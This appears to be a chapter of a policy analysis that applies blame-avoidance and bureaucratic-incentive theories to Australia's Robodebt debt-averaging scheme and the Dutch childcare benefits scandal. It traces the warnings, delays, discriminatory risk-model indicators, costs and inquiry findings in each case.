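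### Blame before and after a launch

The most familiar reason to expect a public agency to be cautious is that officials want to avoid blame. Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argues that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. A minister who thinks this way would rather miss the credit for a successful AI system than answer for a disastrous one. The theory therefore predicts that agencies will delay deployment, run pilots and seek outside approval.

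Some ways of avoiding blame do nothing for safety, including two that Weaver lists, passing the buck and giving up discretion. Automation may appeal to officials because a minister who leaves refusals to a formula no longer has to defend each one. Hinterleitner and Sager (2016), in *Anticipatory and reactive forms of blame avoidance*, add keeping a policy out of public view and delegating it to contractors or independent bodies. A quiet launch through a contractor protects the minister but makes faults harder to notice and responsibility harder to trace.

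According to Hinterleitner and Sager, before officials are blamed, they weigh protection from blame against the credit they would give up for it. Once they are blamed, they devote all their resources to defending themselves, for example by justifying the policy, announcing symbolic reforms or demoting a subordinate. The same wish to avoid blame that delays the launch of an AI system therefore makes it harder to admit a mistake afterwards.

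An example with invented numbers shows how the same official can be cautious before a launch and stubborn after it. Suppose postponing a launch brings one unit of blame, while launching carries a 10% chance of a scandal that brings 20 units. The expected blame from launching is two units, so the official waits. Now suppose the system is already running when an internal report finds that it is wrongly accusing people. Stopping it means admitting the error, which brings a certain 20 units of blame. Carrying on brings 30 units if the report becomes public while the official is still in the job. If the chance of that is 40%, the expected blame from carrying on is 12 units, so the official keeps the system running.

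The official in this example would stop the system only if the chance of exposure were above two-thirds. Courts, journalists and auditors could therefore get the official to stop sooner by making exposure more likely, even if they knew no more about the fault than the agency did. A successor who had no part in the launch would face less blame for ending the system, so harmful systems should often end soon after a change of minister or government.

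Who can complain also matters. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2007) models a public-spirited regulator who also wants to look competent. The regulated company knows its true costs and threatens to publicize the regulator's mistakes, but only when the regulator has been too tough. Less able regulators then protect their reputations by being generous too often.

Leaver tested the model on the state commissions that regulate US electricity prices, reasoning that commissioners with longer terms worry less about their next job. A term of six years instead of five was associated with a rise of about six percentage points in the chance that a commission would review a utility's prices in a given year. The difference was about twice as large when operating costs were lowest and a review was most likely to cut prices. An extra year in the term was also associated with savings of roughly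 $20 a year for the average household. These are associations across states, but they fit the explanation that officials avoid provoking an organized critic better than the explanation that they take bribes.

The organized critics in an AI deployment may be a vendor protecting its contract or a finance ministry waiting for savings. If they complain loudly about delay and the people the system wrongly accuses have no way to be heard, an organization that wants to avoid criticism will launch on time. The same organization has more reason to wait where patients' groups or civil liberties lawyers are better organized.

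Blame can also do some good. Hood argues in *The Blame Game* that it can help pin down responsibility. An official who has to personally sign a test report has a selfish reason to make sure that someone ran the test, though not necessarily to publish bad results. *On credit and blame* mentions officials who use evaluations to make their policies look better than they are. It also cautions that analysts invoke blame far more often than they understand how it works. Hinterleitner and Sager point out that successful blame avoidance leaves no scandal to study. Case reports of failures will therefore miss the agencies that were nervous enough to cancel a bad system, so a fair test must also look for cancelled projects.

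| Theory | Prediction about AI deployment | Observation that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete contracts | Private owners cut unspecified safeguards more than public ones do, provided public officials take the harm into account | Safeguards in public and private organizations that face similar competition |
| Exit and voice | Harmful systems run longer when the people affected can neither leave nor organize | Time to stop for captive users and for those who can switch, and for organized and scattered groups |
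| Several tasks | Checking declines when managers reward savings or speed, with or without rivals | Staff time spent on testing before and after a savings target begins |
| Career concerns | Officials hurry if their promoters value launches, and test if their promoters value accuracy | Launch dates compared with promotions and job changes |
| Blame avoidance before launch | Officials postpone or cancel risky systems, or shift responsibility to others | The share of proposed systems that agencies delay or cancel, and their reasons |
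| Blame avoidance after launch | Officials resist internal warnings until exposure is likely or a successor takes over | The event that immediately preceded each shutdown, such as a warning, a court ruling or a change of minister |

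## Robodebt in Australia

In 2015, the Department of Human Services, which paid Australia's welfare benefits and had no competitors, began the scheme later known as Robodebt. The department raised debts by a method that government lawyers had questioned before the scheme began, and kept using it until November 2019.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, investigated how this happened. It obtained more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses. This evidence gives an unusually detailed view of the pressures inside an organization without competitors.

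### How averaging made false debts

Australian law bases these benefits on what a person actually earns each fortnight. The tax office's records showed only the total an employer paid and the period of employment, which the employer could list as the whole financial year even if the person had worked for only part of it. Income averaging divides the total equally among the fortnights in that period.

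Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, when she earns nothing. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year. The software spreads this evenly over 26 fortnights and calculates that she earned A$1,000 in each, including those for which she truthfully reported zero.

To see what this could cost her, take a simplified benefit of A$500 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. (These rules are invented, but the 10% penalty is real.)

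| | Actual earnings | Averaged earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings in each fortnight on benefits | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Correct benefit for those earnings | A$500 | A$50 |
| Apparent overpayment each fortnight | A$0 | A$450 |
| Apparent debt over 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,850 |
| Debt with a 10% penalty | A$0 | A$6,435 |

Averaging does no harm to someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. It would also have worked in this example if the employer had given the exact dates of the job. But most people on benefits had irregular earnings, so the method was least reliable for the people the department used it on.

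For years before Robodebt, Human Services compared tax and benefit records but treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Each year, its staff picked the 20,000 or so most suspicious files, contacted the recipients and, if that didn't settle the matter, required employers to provide detailed pay records. The Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), explains how Robodebt reversed the burden of proof. Recipients now had to go online and disprove the tax office's figure. Otherwise, the software averaged the figure and raised a debt, in most cases without an official looking at the file.

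Disproving the figure could require payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. Many letters went to old addresses. Some people logged on and confirmed that the annual total was correct, without any warning that the software would then average it.

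By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, or 76% of those who had been through the online system. Human Services defended its record by saying that about 80% of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had led to a debt. Critics called the remaining 20% an error rate, but that figure probably understated the errors, because many of the debts counted as successes came from averaging. After the department revised the process in 2017, about 48% of letters led to no debt, according to a summary of the inquiry's report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

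### From a backlog to a budget measure

The idea came from Human Services' compliance branch, whose managers faced a backlog and growing pressure in 2014 to review more cases. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme, quotes an internal email with a figure of 260,000 people with mismatches in one year. The department could review about 30,000 of them.

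Human Services made the payments, but a separate Department of Social Services was responsible for the law. Human Services presented the idea to Social Services officials in October 2014. One later testified that it had seemed laughable, and another that it was bad enough to make him want to swear, but neither told Human Services. On November 7, a policy official at Social Services wrote that averaging "does not accord with legislation" and that he could not see how anyone would defend the debts in court. On December 18, a departmental lawyer advised that such debts "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". Social Services did not pass these conclusions on to Human Services before Christmas.

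By then, Human Services had its own evidence that the method was unreliable. In a 2014 analysis, just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff had worked out manually. Another internal document recorded that averaging increased debts by 13%. The department had therefore tested averaging before any minister approved it, and went ahead despite the results.

On November 12, Mark Withnell, the Human Services manager responsible for the work, told colleagues that it would probably save nearly A$1 billion over four years. He suggested keeping the savings available as an "offset", which a department can use to pay for its other proposals.

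Scott Morrison became Minister for Social Services on December 23. A week later Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, interrupted her leave to brief him, and he asked for options to protect the integrity of welfare spending. By January 8, officials were telling one another he wanted the brief the following week. That month he told an interviewer he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat".

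On January 20, Social Services sent Human Services its objections. Three days later, Withnell's revised draft no longer mentioned averaging or the need for new legislation. Social Services objected again, and the legal warning was put back in softer language.

The result was an executive minute (a formal briefing for ministers) dated February 12, 2015. It proposed reviewing 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, for estimated gross savings of A$1.2 billion. According to the briefing, the plan would need a change in the law. Morrison signed it on February 20, authorizing the two departments to develop the proposal and the necessary legislation.

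By March 3, eleven days later, Human Services had drafted a budget proposal stating that no legislation was required. The version that went to Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee included a promise of "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". It kept the 866,857 reviews and estimated savings of A$1.1 billion. Because the numbers had barely changed, the Royal Commission did not find it credible that anyone closely involved believed the department had given up averaging. Changing the law would have meant rewriting the terms of people's benefits years after they had received them, and would have met opposition in Parliament. The committee approved the measure on March 25.

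The Department of Finance, which has to agree to the costings of budget measures, did not stop the scheme either. The Royal Commission recommended that the welfare departments document their assumptions and data sources so that Finance could "properly investigate and test" them, which suggests that Finance could not do so in 2015. One assumption was that hundreds of thousands of unexamined mismatches must contain hundreds of thousands of debts. This was doubtful because staff had already reviewed the most suspicious files from those years and had probably recovered most of the money.

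The government announced the measure in the May 2015 budget. Under the proposal, it was to start on July 1, and officials concentrated on removing obstacles to starting on time. They ran a pilot with 2,600 people in May and June. About 60% did not respond, far more than the budget estimates had assumed, and each of them could have their income averaged. Officials drafted a brief on the results for Campbell, but according to an email that November, it would not go to her.

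The first full version, in which staff still handled the cases, started on time. The online system followed with a limited release in July 2016, and by September it was sending 20,000 letters a week. No one had properly evaluated the pilot or tested the screens with users, which was due to happen in 2017. The software sometimes deleted earnings that people had declared, or counted the same job twice because the employer's name was written in two different ways.

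The government had meanwhile extended the scheme to later years, and in December 2016 it counted further savings toward its plan for a balanced budget. Promising these savings made the scheme harder to stop. The Royal Commission concluded that the focus on savings and targets meant "it was never an option to stop".

### The warnings and the time to stop

The scheme continued through a long series of warnings from inside and outside the government.

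| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 7, 2014 | Social Services policy staff advise that averaging conflicts with the law | Human Services continues to develop the plan |
| December 18, 2014 | A Social Services lawyer doubts that the debts would be lawful | The budget proposal leaves out averaging |
| May–June 2015 | About 60% of people in the pilot do not respond | The scheme starts on July 1 |
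| Early 2016 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, tells managers that staff cannot investigate cases properly | The online version goes ahead |
| December 2016–January 2017 | The press reports false debts, and the Australian Council of Social Service writes to the minister | Ministers defend averaging but revise the process |
| March 8, 2017 | A tribunal member decides that averaging is not sufficient evidence of a debt | Human Services neither appeals nor changes its method |
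| April 2017 | The Ombudsman reports technical faults but accepts that the debts are accurate | Ministers cite the report in the scheme's defense |
| July 20, 2017 | The barrister Peter Hanks criticizes the scheme's legal basis at a conference | Campbell receives a summary that evening and does not act |
| April 2018 | Terry Carney, a former tribunal member, publishes a legal critique | Social Services asks a law firm for advice |
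| August 14, 2018 | The firm, Clayton Utz, advises that averaging is not permissible | Social Services leaves the advice in draft |
| March 27, 2019 | The government's own solicitors find no legal basis for averaging | Human Services takes five months to brief the Solicitor-General |
| September 24, 2019 | The Solicitor-General confirms that averages alone cannot prove a debt | The minister announces a halt on November 19 |

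The halt came five years and 12 days after the first documented warning. It applied to new debts based only on averaging. The first full version of the scheme started on July 1, 2015, nearly eight months after the warning and four years and four months before the halt. The legal doubts were already on file when it started. Holmes thought that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the beginning of 2017, and even counting from then, the halt took almost three years. The government announced refunds in 2020 and closed the scheme that June.

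Robodebt shows that freedom from competition is not enough to make an organization careful. Judging whether a company would have stopped sooner requires a comparison with private deployments.

The agency was able to stop averaging, and after the bad publicity of early 2017 it did so for some unfinished reviews until August. It also restored a manual step before the software could use averages. But Alan Tudge, the Minister for Human Services, did not reconsider averaging itself or the reversed burden of proof. By July 2017 he knew that at least two people had died by suicide and that their families considered the scheme a factor.

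The government also made complaining less effective. Tudge used information about individual recipients in the media to discourage criticism, which the Royal Commission called an abuse of power. People who appealed to the tribunal could get their own debts set aside, but the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions. Human Services corrected those cases and kept averaging other recipients' income, as the theory of exit and voice predicts.

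The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, could have connected those cases. But Social Services withheld its 2014 legal advice from his 2017 investigation. When his staff asked again, officials provided the advice but falsely explained that Human Services had since changed its plan. In 2019 a new Ombudsman questioned the scheme's legality in a draft report. Renée Leon, who had replaced Campbell as head of Human Services, told him that the legal position was "not uncertain", and he removed the section.

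Leon's conduct also complicates the prediction that a successor who had no part in launching a system will be quicker to end it. She asked her chief counsel, Annette Musolino, at least twice whether the scheme was lawful, and Musolino assured her that it was. A new minister, Michael Keenan, received similar assurances after taking over in December 2017. Both newcomers depended on advice from a department that had spent a year defending the scheme. Campbell had moved to the top job at Social Services, but the official there who had asked for the Clayton Utz advice never sent it to her.

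The prospect of a court ruling finally stopped the scheme. In February 2019 a recipient named Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court. Human Services recalculated the debt as zero in the hope of ending the case, but a second recipient, Deanna Amato, sued in June. The lawsuits forced the government to get the Solicitor-General's opinion. Even then, five weeks passed before Leon told the new minister, Stuart Robert, about the opinion, and another three before the government halted the scheme.

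### Promised savings, costs and compensation

Published figures for the savings differ widely, mostly because they cover different things.

| Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|
| A$1.2 billion | Gross savings from 866,857 reviews, as estimated in the February 2015 executive minute |
| A$1.1 billion | Gross savings from the same reviews, as estimated in the March 2015 budget proposal |
| A$1.7 billion | Five-year savings from the whole package of welfare measures in the 2015–16 budget |
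| A$4.772 billion | Budgeted savings from the scheme and its extensions, from 2014–15 to 2021–22 |
| A$406 million | Estimated actual savings over those years |
| A$971 million | Estimated cost of setting up, running and unwinding the scheme |

The scheme delivered about 8.5% of the savings forecast in successive budgets and lost A$565 million overall, a figure the government accepted. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* gives A$1.5 billion for the 2015 package, but the Royal Commission's overview gives A$1.7 billion.

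Accounts of the refunds differ too. The Royal Commission reported A$746 million for about 381,000 people, while The Conversation gives A$751 million. SBS's *Government to pay further $475m to robodebt victims in class action settlement* describes a much larger 2020 "payout" of more than A$1.8 billion. That figure appears to include debts that the government cancelled before people had paid them. The Royal Commission put the total debts wiped out at A$1.751 billion, and adding the A$112 million from the first settlement gives A$1.86 billion. Refunds and payments from that settlement together came to only about A$860 million.

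That first settlement came in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to begin. Services Australia, the successor to Human Services, made the payments in September 2022. Its *Robodebt class action settlement* explains that they resembled interest on the money people had repaid. More than half the recipients got less than A$300, and a quarter got less than A$50, according to Money magazine.

The law firm Gordon Legal appealed against the settlement in September 2024, after the Royal Commission had revealed how much officials knew. A year later, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. It would also pay up to A$13.5 million in legal costs and A$60 million for administration, for a total of A$548.5 million (Federal Court of Australia, 2025). The parties proposed that A$403.55 million of the compensation go to claims.

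The court approved the settlement on June 23, 2026. SBS reports about 125,000 registered claimants, so the A$403.55 million would average roughly A$3,200 each. In August, the company that financed the lawsuit appealed over the payout (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*). Services Australia expects fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, and individually assessed payments to start in mid-2028 (*New robodebt class action settlement*).

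If the government pays the full A$548.5 million, the scheme's net cost will reach about A$1.1 billion. The prospect of such a cost did little to restrain anyone in 2015, partly because of the timing. The savings entered the budget within two months of Cabinet's approval, but the refunds came more than five years after the approval and the second round of compensation more than eleven years after.

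### The Royal Commission and Operation Myrtleford

In a sealed chapter of its report, the Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. The anti-corruption commission's inspector then found that its commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest, and an independent reviewer, Geoffrey Nettle, decided the cases deserved investigation. A deputy commissioner opened Operation Myrtleford in April 2025, questioned all six and 33 other witnesses in private hearings, and reported in March 2026.

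| Person and position at the time | Royal Commission's finding | National Anti-Corruption Commission's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, general manager, Human Services | Acted deliberately to mislead Cabinet | Serious corrupt conduct, for intentionally misleading Social Services officials in 2015 |
| Serena Wilson, deputy secretary, Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman | Serious corrupt conduct, for intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017 |
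| Catherine Halbert, group manager, Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman | No corrupt conduct |
| Annette Musolino, chief counsel, Human Services | Failed to give proper legal advice, then overstated the scheme's legal strength | No corrupt conduct |
| Kathryn Campbell, secretary, Human Services | Knew that the proposal would mislead Cabinet and stayed silent | No corrupt conduct |
| Scott Morrison, Minister for Social Services | Allowed Cabinet to be misled by failing to make an obvious inquiry | No corrupt conduct |

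The narrower anti-corruption investigation examined only whether each person's conduct in particular events met the legal definition of corruption. A minister can fail to ask an obvious question without being corrupt, so clearing Morrison of corruption did not overturn the earlier criticism of him. The findings on Campbell and Musolino are harder to reconcile with the Royal Commission's, because the Commission had accused both of knowing concealment.

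In his evidence to the Royal Commission, Morrison replied that officials had told him averaging was an established practice and a "foundational way" in which Human Services worked. The Commission rejected this claim as untrue. He also relied on the checklist in the final budget proposal, according to which legislation was not required. The Commission accepted that the checklist could reflect departmental advice, but thought he should have asked why that advice now contradicted the minute he had just signed. Morrison had apologized for the scheme as prime minister in June 2020, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission*, a briefing by APRA, Australia's financial regulator.

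The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution. It did not have enough admissible evidence to prove an offense beyond reasonable doubt, partly because the law bars prosecutors from using key admissions that witnesses made during its investigation.

### Which pressures the records establish

The pressure to find savings is the best documented. Withnell sent the email about an offset before Morrison was appointed, and other emails from early 2015 record the tight deadlines. Officials who designed the measure did not consider it ready when it went into the budget. Some of them told the Royal Commission that such haste was normal. Holmes accepted this, but found the timetable too short for a measure of that size and complexity.

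Records from the time also show that Morrison wanted welfare savings and quick proposals. They are less clear about how his wishes led officials to drop the legislation, because the minute he signed had called for it. The Royal Commission attributed the officials' silence to pressure to meet the government's budget expectations and to Morrison's instruction to develop the proposal. That is a reasonable inference about motive from the sequence of events.

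From 2017, protecting the government's reputation became a separate reason to continue the scheme. The Royal Commission concluded from Tudge's messages to the prime minister, Malcolm Turnbull, that Tudge revised the process largely to save face. After one recipient's suicide, Campbell and a deputy discussed the need to "work on a narrative". The evidence is weaker for an allegation that Campbell stopped the consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers from delivering a critical report. The Royal Commission inferred this because the firm did not deliver a nearly finished report for which the department had paid. When the anti-corruption investigators demanded the firm's records, it produced eight documents, none of which mentioned such an instruction.

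The case for career motives, which economic theory would predict, rests mostly on inference, though one compliance manager testified that he was afraid to deliver bad news. The Royal Commission inferred that Musolino avoided recommending independent legal advice in 2017 because her superiors feared the professional consequences of hearing that averaging was unlawful. It also thought that she reassured Leon in 2018 partly to avoid explaining her earlier silence. Both explanations are plausible, but they depend on inferring her motives from what she did not write down. Neither inquiry's main findings rest on evidence that anyone earned a promotion or a bonus by launching the scheme on time.

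## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

For about ten years, the Dutch tax authority made parents repay a whole year's childcare benefit over small mistakes, and it treated many of them as fraudsters. As with Robodebt, the people affected had no other provider. But the Dutch authority used a machine learning model to choose which applications to check, and its staff made every decision that followed.

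Two parliamentary inquiries investigated the scandal. *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"; Parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag, 2020) relies on internal documents and sworn testimony from ministers and senior officials. It spends little time on the risk model because parliament had asked the committee to find out who knew about the harsh treatment and why it lasted. *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to People and the Law"; Parlementaire enquêtecommissie Fraudebeleid en Dienstverlening, 2024) covers the model.

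### How a small error became a large debt

The childcare benefit dates from 2005. The tax authority's benefits division paid it, while the Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment made the rules. Parents received the money in advance, based on estimates of their income and hours of care. Those with the lowest incomes got the most, so they had the most to repay if something went wrong. One official testified that misjudging the hours by 30 minutes a day could leave a parent owing €1,200 at the end of the year.

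That debt at least reflected a real overpayment. Under a much harsher rule, known as "all or nothing", the division demanded repayment of the entire year's benefit when it found a defect such as a missing signature or a shortfall in the parent's own contribution. The parent had usually already spent the money on childcare.

Suppose a year of care costs €11,000. The benefit covers €10,000 and the parent should pay the other €1,000, but she can prove that she paid only €900. (The figures are invented.)

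| Method | What she repays |
|---|---|
| All or nothing | €10,000 |
| Cut the benefit by 10%, the missing share of her contribution | €1,000 |
| Collect only the missing contribution | €100 |
| Recalculate the benefit from the costs she paid, the rule since December 2019 | €91 |

The law did not clearly require the first method. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on bills and is also the highest court for such disputes, recommended a hardship clause for distressing cases. The cabinet refused, arguing that the benefits division had to work like a machine and that exceptions would disrupt it. In 2009 the state's own lawyer advised the division to reduce the benefit and assess each parent individually. He thought setting the benefit at zero was also arguable, as long as parents could still prove their costs. The division adopted the strict reading without letting parents prove their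 costs or getting a minister's approval, and relied on the courts to confirm it.

Parents who owed money could normally ask for a payment plan they could afford, and the division stopped active collection after two years. If it attributed the debt to intent or gross negligence, they had to repay everything in 24 equal monthly installments, or €417 a month on a debt of €10,000. The authority could seize the car or force the sale of the home of anyone who fell behind. It applied the label of intent or gross negligence to between 25,000 and 35,000 people from 2012 to 2019. The government later reviewed a sample of these cases and found the label unjustified by current standards in 94% of them.

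### What the risk model did

The division began using its risk classification model in April 2013, for both childcare and rent benefits. The model was trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications. It weighed a few dozen indicators to assign a risk score to each new application or change to an existing one. Every month, before the payments went out, specialist staff reviewed the applications with the highest scores.

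A high score did not by itself reduce anyone's benefit. New applicants waited for their money while staff checked the claim and often asked for evidence. Existing recipients kept the old amount until staff had decided on the change. According to the division's own study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), the model selected nearly 93,000 applications from just over 80,000 people, and staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of cases. Those decisions are weak evidence that the model was accurate, because staff checking childcare claims were applying rules that the government later abandoned as too harsh.

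From at least March 2016 until October 2018, one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found three unlawful practices in its July 2020 report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. The division had processed the second nationalities of Dutch citizens without needing them, used nationality in the model when a less intrusive method was available, and used nationality to look for organized fraud. The regulator also found the second and third practices discriminatory.

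Dropping nationality as an indicator did not end the discrimination. A government analysis in 2022 found that another indicator, the age of a person's citizen service number, also had a discriminatory effect. Immigrants get this number when they arrive, so its age can indicate that someone was born abroad. The people selected were often single, on low incomes and without Dutch nationality.

Amnesty International argued in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that using nationality in this way was racial profiling. It also objected that the officials reviewing an application could not see why it had scored highly. According to the division's summary, the 2024 inquiry found that the model lacked statistically relevant indicators and did not correct for bias. The division also confused the risk of an error with the risk of fraud. It did not adopt a privacy impact assessment until March 2021, eight months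 after permanently shutting down the model.

### Harm with and without the model

Most of the harm did not depend on the model. For its 2024 study, the division compared 1,200 applications that the model had selected with 1,200 that staff had reviewed for other reasons, and found no sign that staff treated the model's cases more harshly. Among childcare applicants who had not fully answered a request for evidence, 71 of 221 (32%) in the group the model selected got a reminder, compared with 14 of 197 (7%) in the other group.

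Two outside professors checked the design and results. However, the comparison group for rent benefits was unsuitable, and the study did not assess whether the model had picked the right people. It is therefore not evidence against the finding of discrimination. The model made some people more likely to face a check, and the division's rules and habits determined the consequences of that check.

Of the people the model selected, the state has recognized about 5,500, or 7%, as victims of the scandal. It has recognized tens of thousands of parents in all, so the model apparently never selected most of the victims.

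Many parents came to the benefits division's attention through group investigations. In August 2013 the tax authority set up a team, known by its Dutch initials, CAF, to pursue people who organized fraud. When CAF suspected a childcare business, the benefits division often stopped payments to all its customers and demanded proof from each of them. A senior manager described such groups as 80% wrong and 20% honest, but later testified that this was only an assumption.

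In the CAF 11 case, the division decided on April 10, 2014 to stop paying benefits to about 302 parents who used the childminding agency Dadim. Even if the 80% figure had been right, about 60 of them would have been innocent. Investigators did not inspect the agency's records until late May, when they and prosecutors concluded that it had committed no fraud. The division still made most of the parents repay their benefits for 2012, 2013 and 2014. It could do all this on a suspicion about the agency, without a risk score.

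### A savings target for fraud control

Haste had weakened the system from the beginning. Politicians wanted the benefits to start on time, mainly because one of them was tied to a health insurance reform, and the division worked with inadequate software until 2011. It could check claims only after paying them, sometimes five years later. This left honest parents with old debts and gave criminals an opportunity for fraud.

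The coalition government of 2010 promised to recover wrongly paid benefits whatever the amount, and it cut the tax authority's budget. In the spring of 2013, the media reported that a gang had brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. The fraud involved rent and healthcare benefits, but the response covered childcare too. Frans Weekers, the state secretary (junior minister) for finance, told the division's staff that enough was enough. A new management team on fraud wrote in its first set of minutes that "the good will suffer with the bad", without explaining how to prevent it.

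*Ongekend onrecht* blames an "overheated political need" for fraud control, but Parliament's wishes were mixed. In 2010 it had passed a motion asking the government to pursue fraudulent childminding agencies and spare parents who had acted in good faith. Ministers replied that parents were responsible for their own claims. A cabinet committee under Prime Minister Mark Rutte added a call for proportionate treatment to its 2013 letter on fraud, but the division had already adopted its harsh approach.

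A business case drawn up after the summer of 2013 turned the pressure into a financial target. The division would get €25 million a year for extra checks and had to earn it back each year by paying out less in unjustified benefits. Of this money, €16.5 million came from the childcare budget of the Ministry of Social Affairs. The division's director, Gerard Blankestijn, hired about 100 people from April 2014. He testified that the ministries "wanted to see that money back", and he reported on the target until he left the job.

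His successor, Agaath Cleyndert, had to postpone decisions on 1,950 objections by six weeks on her second working day, in December 2018. As the theory of multiple tasks predicts, the staff who should have handled them had spent the last months of the year on extra checks to meet the target.

The target is not the whole explanation, because the division had adopted the all-or-nothing rule four years before the business case. But the target rewarded the division for each benefit it refused under that rule, whether or not the refusal was fair. An official advisory committee later called the target an improper incentive that led to a form of moral corruption. Weekers testified that a business case does no harm if nobody treats it as a target. Rutte also considered hard targets unwise, although his cabinet committee had confirmed that new fraud measures should have business cases.

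The savings were small compared with the cost of redress. In January 2021 the government responded to the first inquiry with measures that included a flat payment of €30,000 to each victim (Rijksoverheid, *Kamerbrief met reactie kabinet op rapport 'Ongekend onrecht'*, 2021). For the 5,500 victims selected by the model alone, that comes to €165 million, compared with €125 million for five years of the savings target. The full cost of redress has run into billions of euros.

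The regulator also fined the finance ministry €2.75 million in December 2021, and €3.7 million in 2022 over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. The ministry had accepted the findings on nationality in July 2020, as the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021) reminded parliament on the day of the first fine. The 2021 fine was about a ninth of one year's savings target, and it only moved money from one part of the state to another.

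### The warnings and the time to stop

Officials, judges and the National Ombudsman all gave warnings.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | The state's lawyer recommends assessing each parent individually | The division adopts the strict reading |
| October 2, 2012 | The head of the tax authority tells Weekers that parents may owe as much as a typical year's salary | Weekers prefers to collect only the missing contribution, but gives way after a court ruling |
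| August 2013 | Social affairs officials tell their minister, Lodewijk Asscher, that full recovery is a very severe penalty for parents who did not know the rules | Asscher asks for better information for parents |
| November–December 2014 | The tax authority proposes to base the benefit on the costs parents have paid | Social affairs officials reject the idea without putting a proposal to Asscher |
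| March 8, 2017 | The Council of State finds that the division broke the rules when it stopped a CAF 11 parent's benefit | The division asks the parents' lawyer for more documents |
| March 13, 2017 | Sandra Palmen, the division's legal specialist, calls its conduct reprehensible and recommends compensation | Managers discuss her memo but do not follow the advice |
| August 9, 2017 | The Ombudsman criticizes the treatment of 232 families in CAF 11 and recommends compensation | Ministers treat the case as an isolated one |
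| September 2017 | Pieter Omtzigt, a member of parliament, asks whether parents suffered needless harm | The government answers that it has seen no sign of this |
| Early June 2019 | Questions from the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws expose the weak basis for CAF 11 | The state secretary, Menno Snel, wants to pay compensation but waits for an advisory committee |

The time to stop depends on the practice, because each ended separately.

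| Practice | First clear warning | End | Time to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing recovery | October 2, 2012 | December 25, 2019 | Almost 7 years and 3 months |
| Stopping benefits for whole groups | February 2014, when a manager raised the risk to honest parents | Mid-2016 | More than 2 years |
| Nationality in the risk model | April 2017, when the regulator received a tip | October 2018 | About 18 months |
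| The risk model itself | April 2017 | November 2019 | About 2 years and 7 months |
| Refusing payment plans because of presumed intent | February 2018, when the Ombudsman asked about the consequences | November 2019 | About 21 months |

All-or-nothing recovery continued for about ten years after the lawyer's advice, twice as long as Robodebt's averaging did after its first warning. But 2012 is a fairer starting point, because the lawyer had called the strict approach arguable.

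The tax authority could have removed the discriminatory indicator sooner. When the regulator asked about the tip, the authority replied in July 2017 that it did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks. The division's director admitted in April 2019 that the authority's answers had been incorrect or incomplete. Nextens, a Dutch tax news service, reported that by then a childminding agency had known for years that officials were recording parents' second nationalities in a spreadsheet.

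These warnings had little to do with the model's shutdown. The division stopped running it in November 2019 because it needed the staff for a growing backlog of objections and complaints. It made the decision permanent in July 2020, when it acknowledged that the model did not comply with privacy law.

New ministers did not end the harm quickly either, although the theory of blame avoidance suggests they would. Eric Wiebes replaced Weekers in 2014, and Snel took over in October 2017. Neither had launched the policy, but officials presented the problems to them as individual fraud cases. Wiebes grew suspicious and, in 2016, called in his officials to explain one of these cases. He testified that they told him so many stories about dishonest parents that he dropped his objections.

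### Why complaints did not work

Parliament, the courts and officials were each supposed to notice and correct this kind of injustice. Parliament had passed the benefits law without a hardship clause. It later voted down a motion for an independent investigation into large repayments, and another to collect only the missing contribution from parents in one fraud case. It also received false answers and incomplete documents. Members did not see Palmen's full 2017 memo until December 4, 2020, after the inquiry had read out the crucial passages at a public hearing.

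The courts made the strict rule harder to abandon. On December 17, 2012, officials proposed letting parents in one case pay only the missing contribution, and Weekers agreed. Two days later the Council of State upheld full recovery, and his officials then told him that the law required it. The division had chosen the strict reading itself, but officials treated it as binding after judges approved it.

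Legal scholars disagree about how much freedom the rulings left the division. Zijlstra, who wrote a paper for the 2020 inquiry, thought they left almost no room for leniency. Michiel Scheltema, a former government commissioner for administrative law, argued that the division should have reconsidered before the courts did, since it could see the consequences better. The Council of State reversed its position on October 23, 2019, two weeks after ministers decided to develop a proportional rule.

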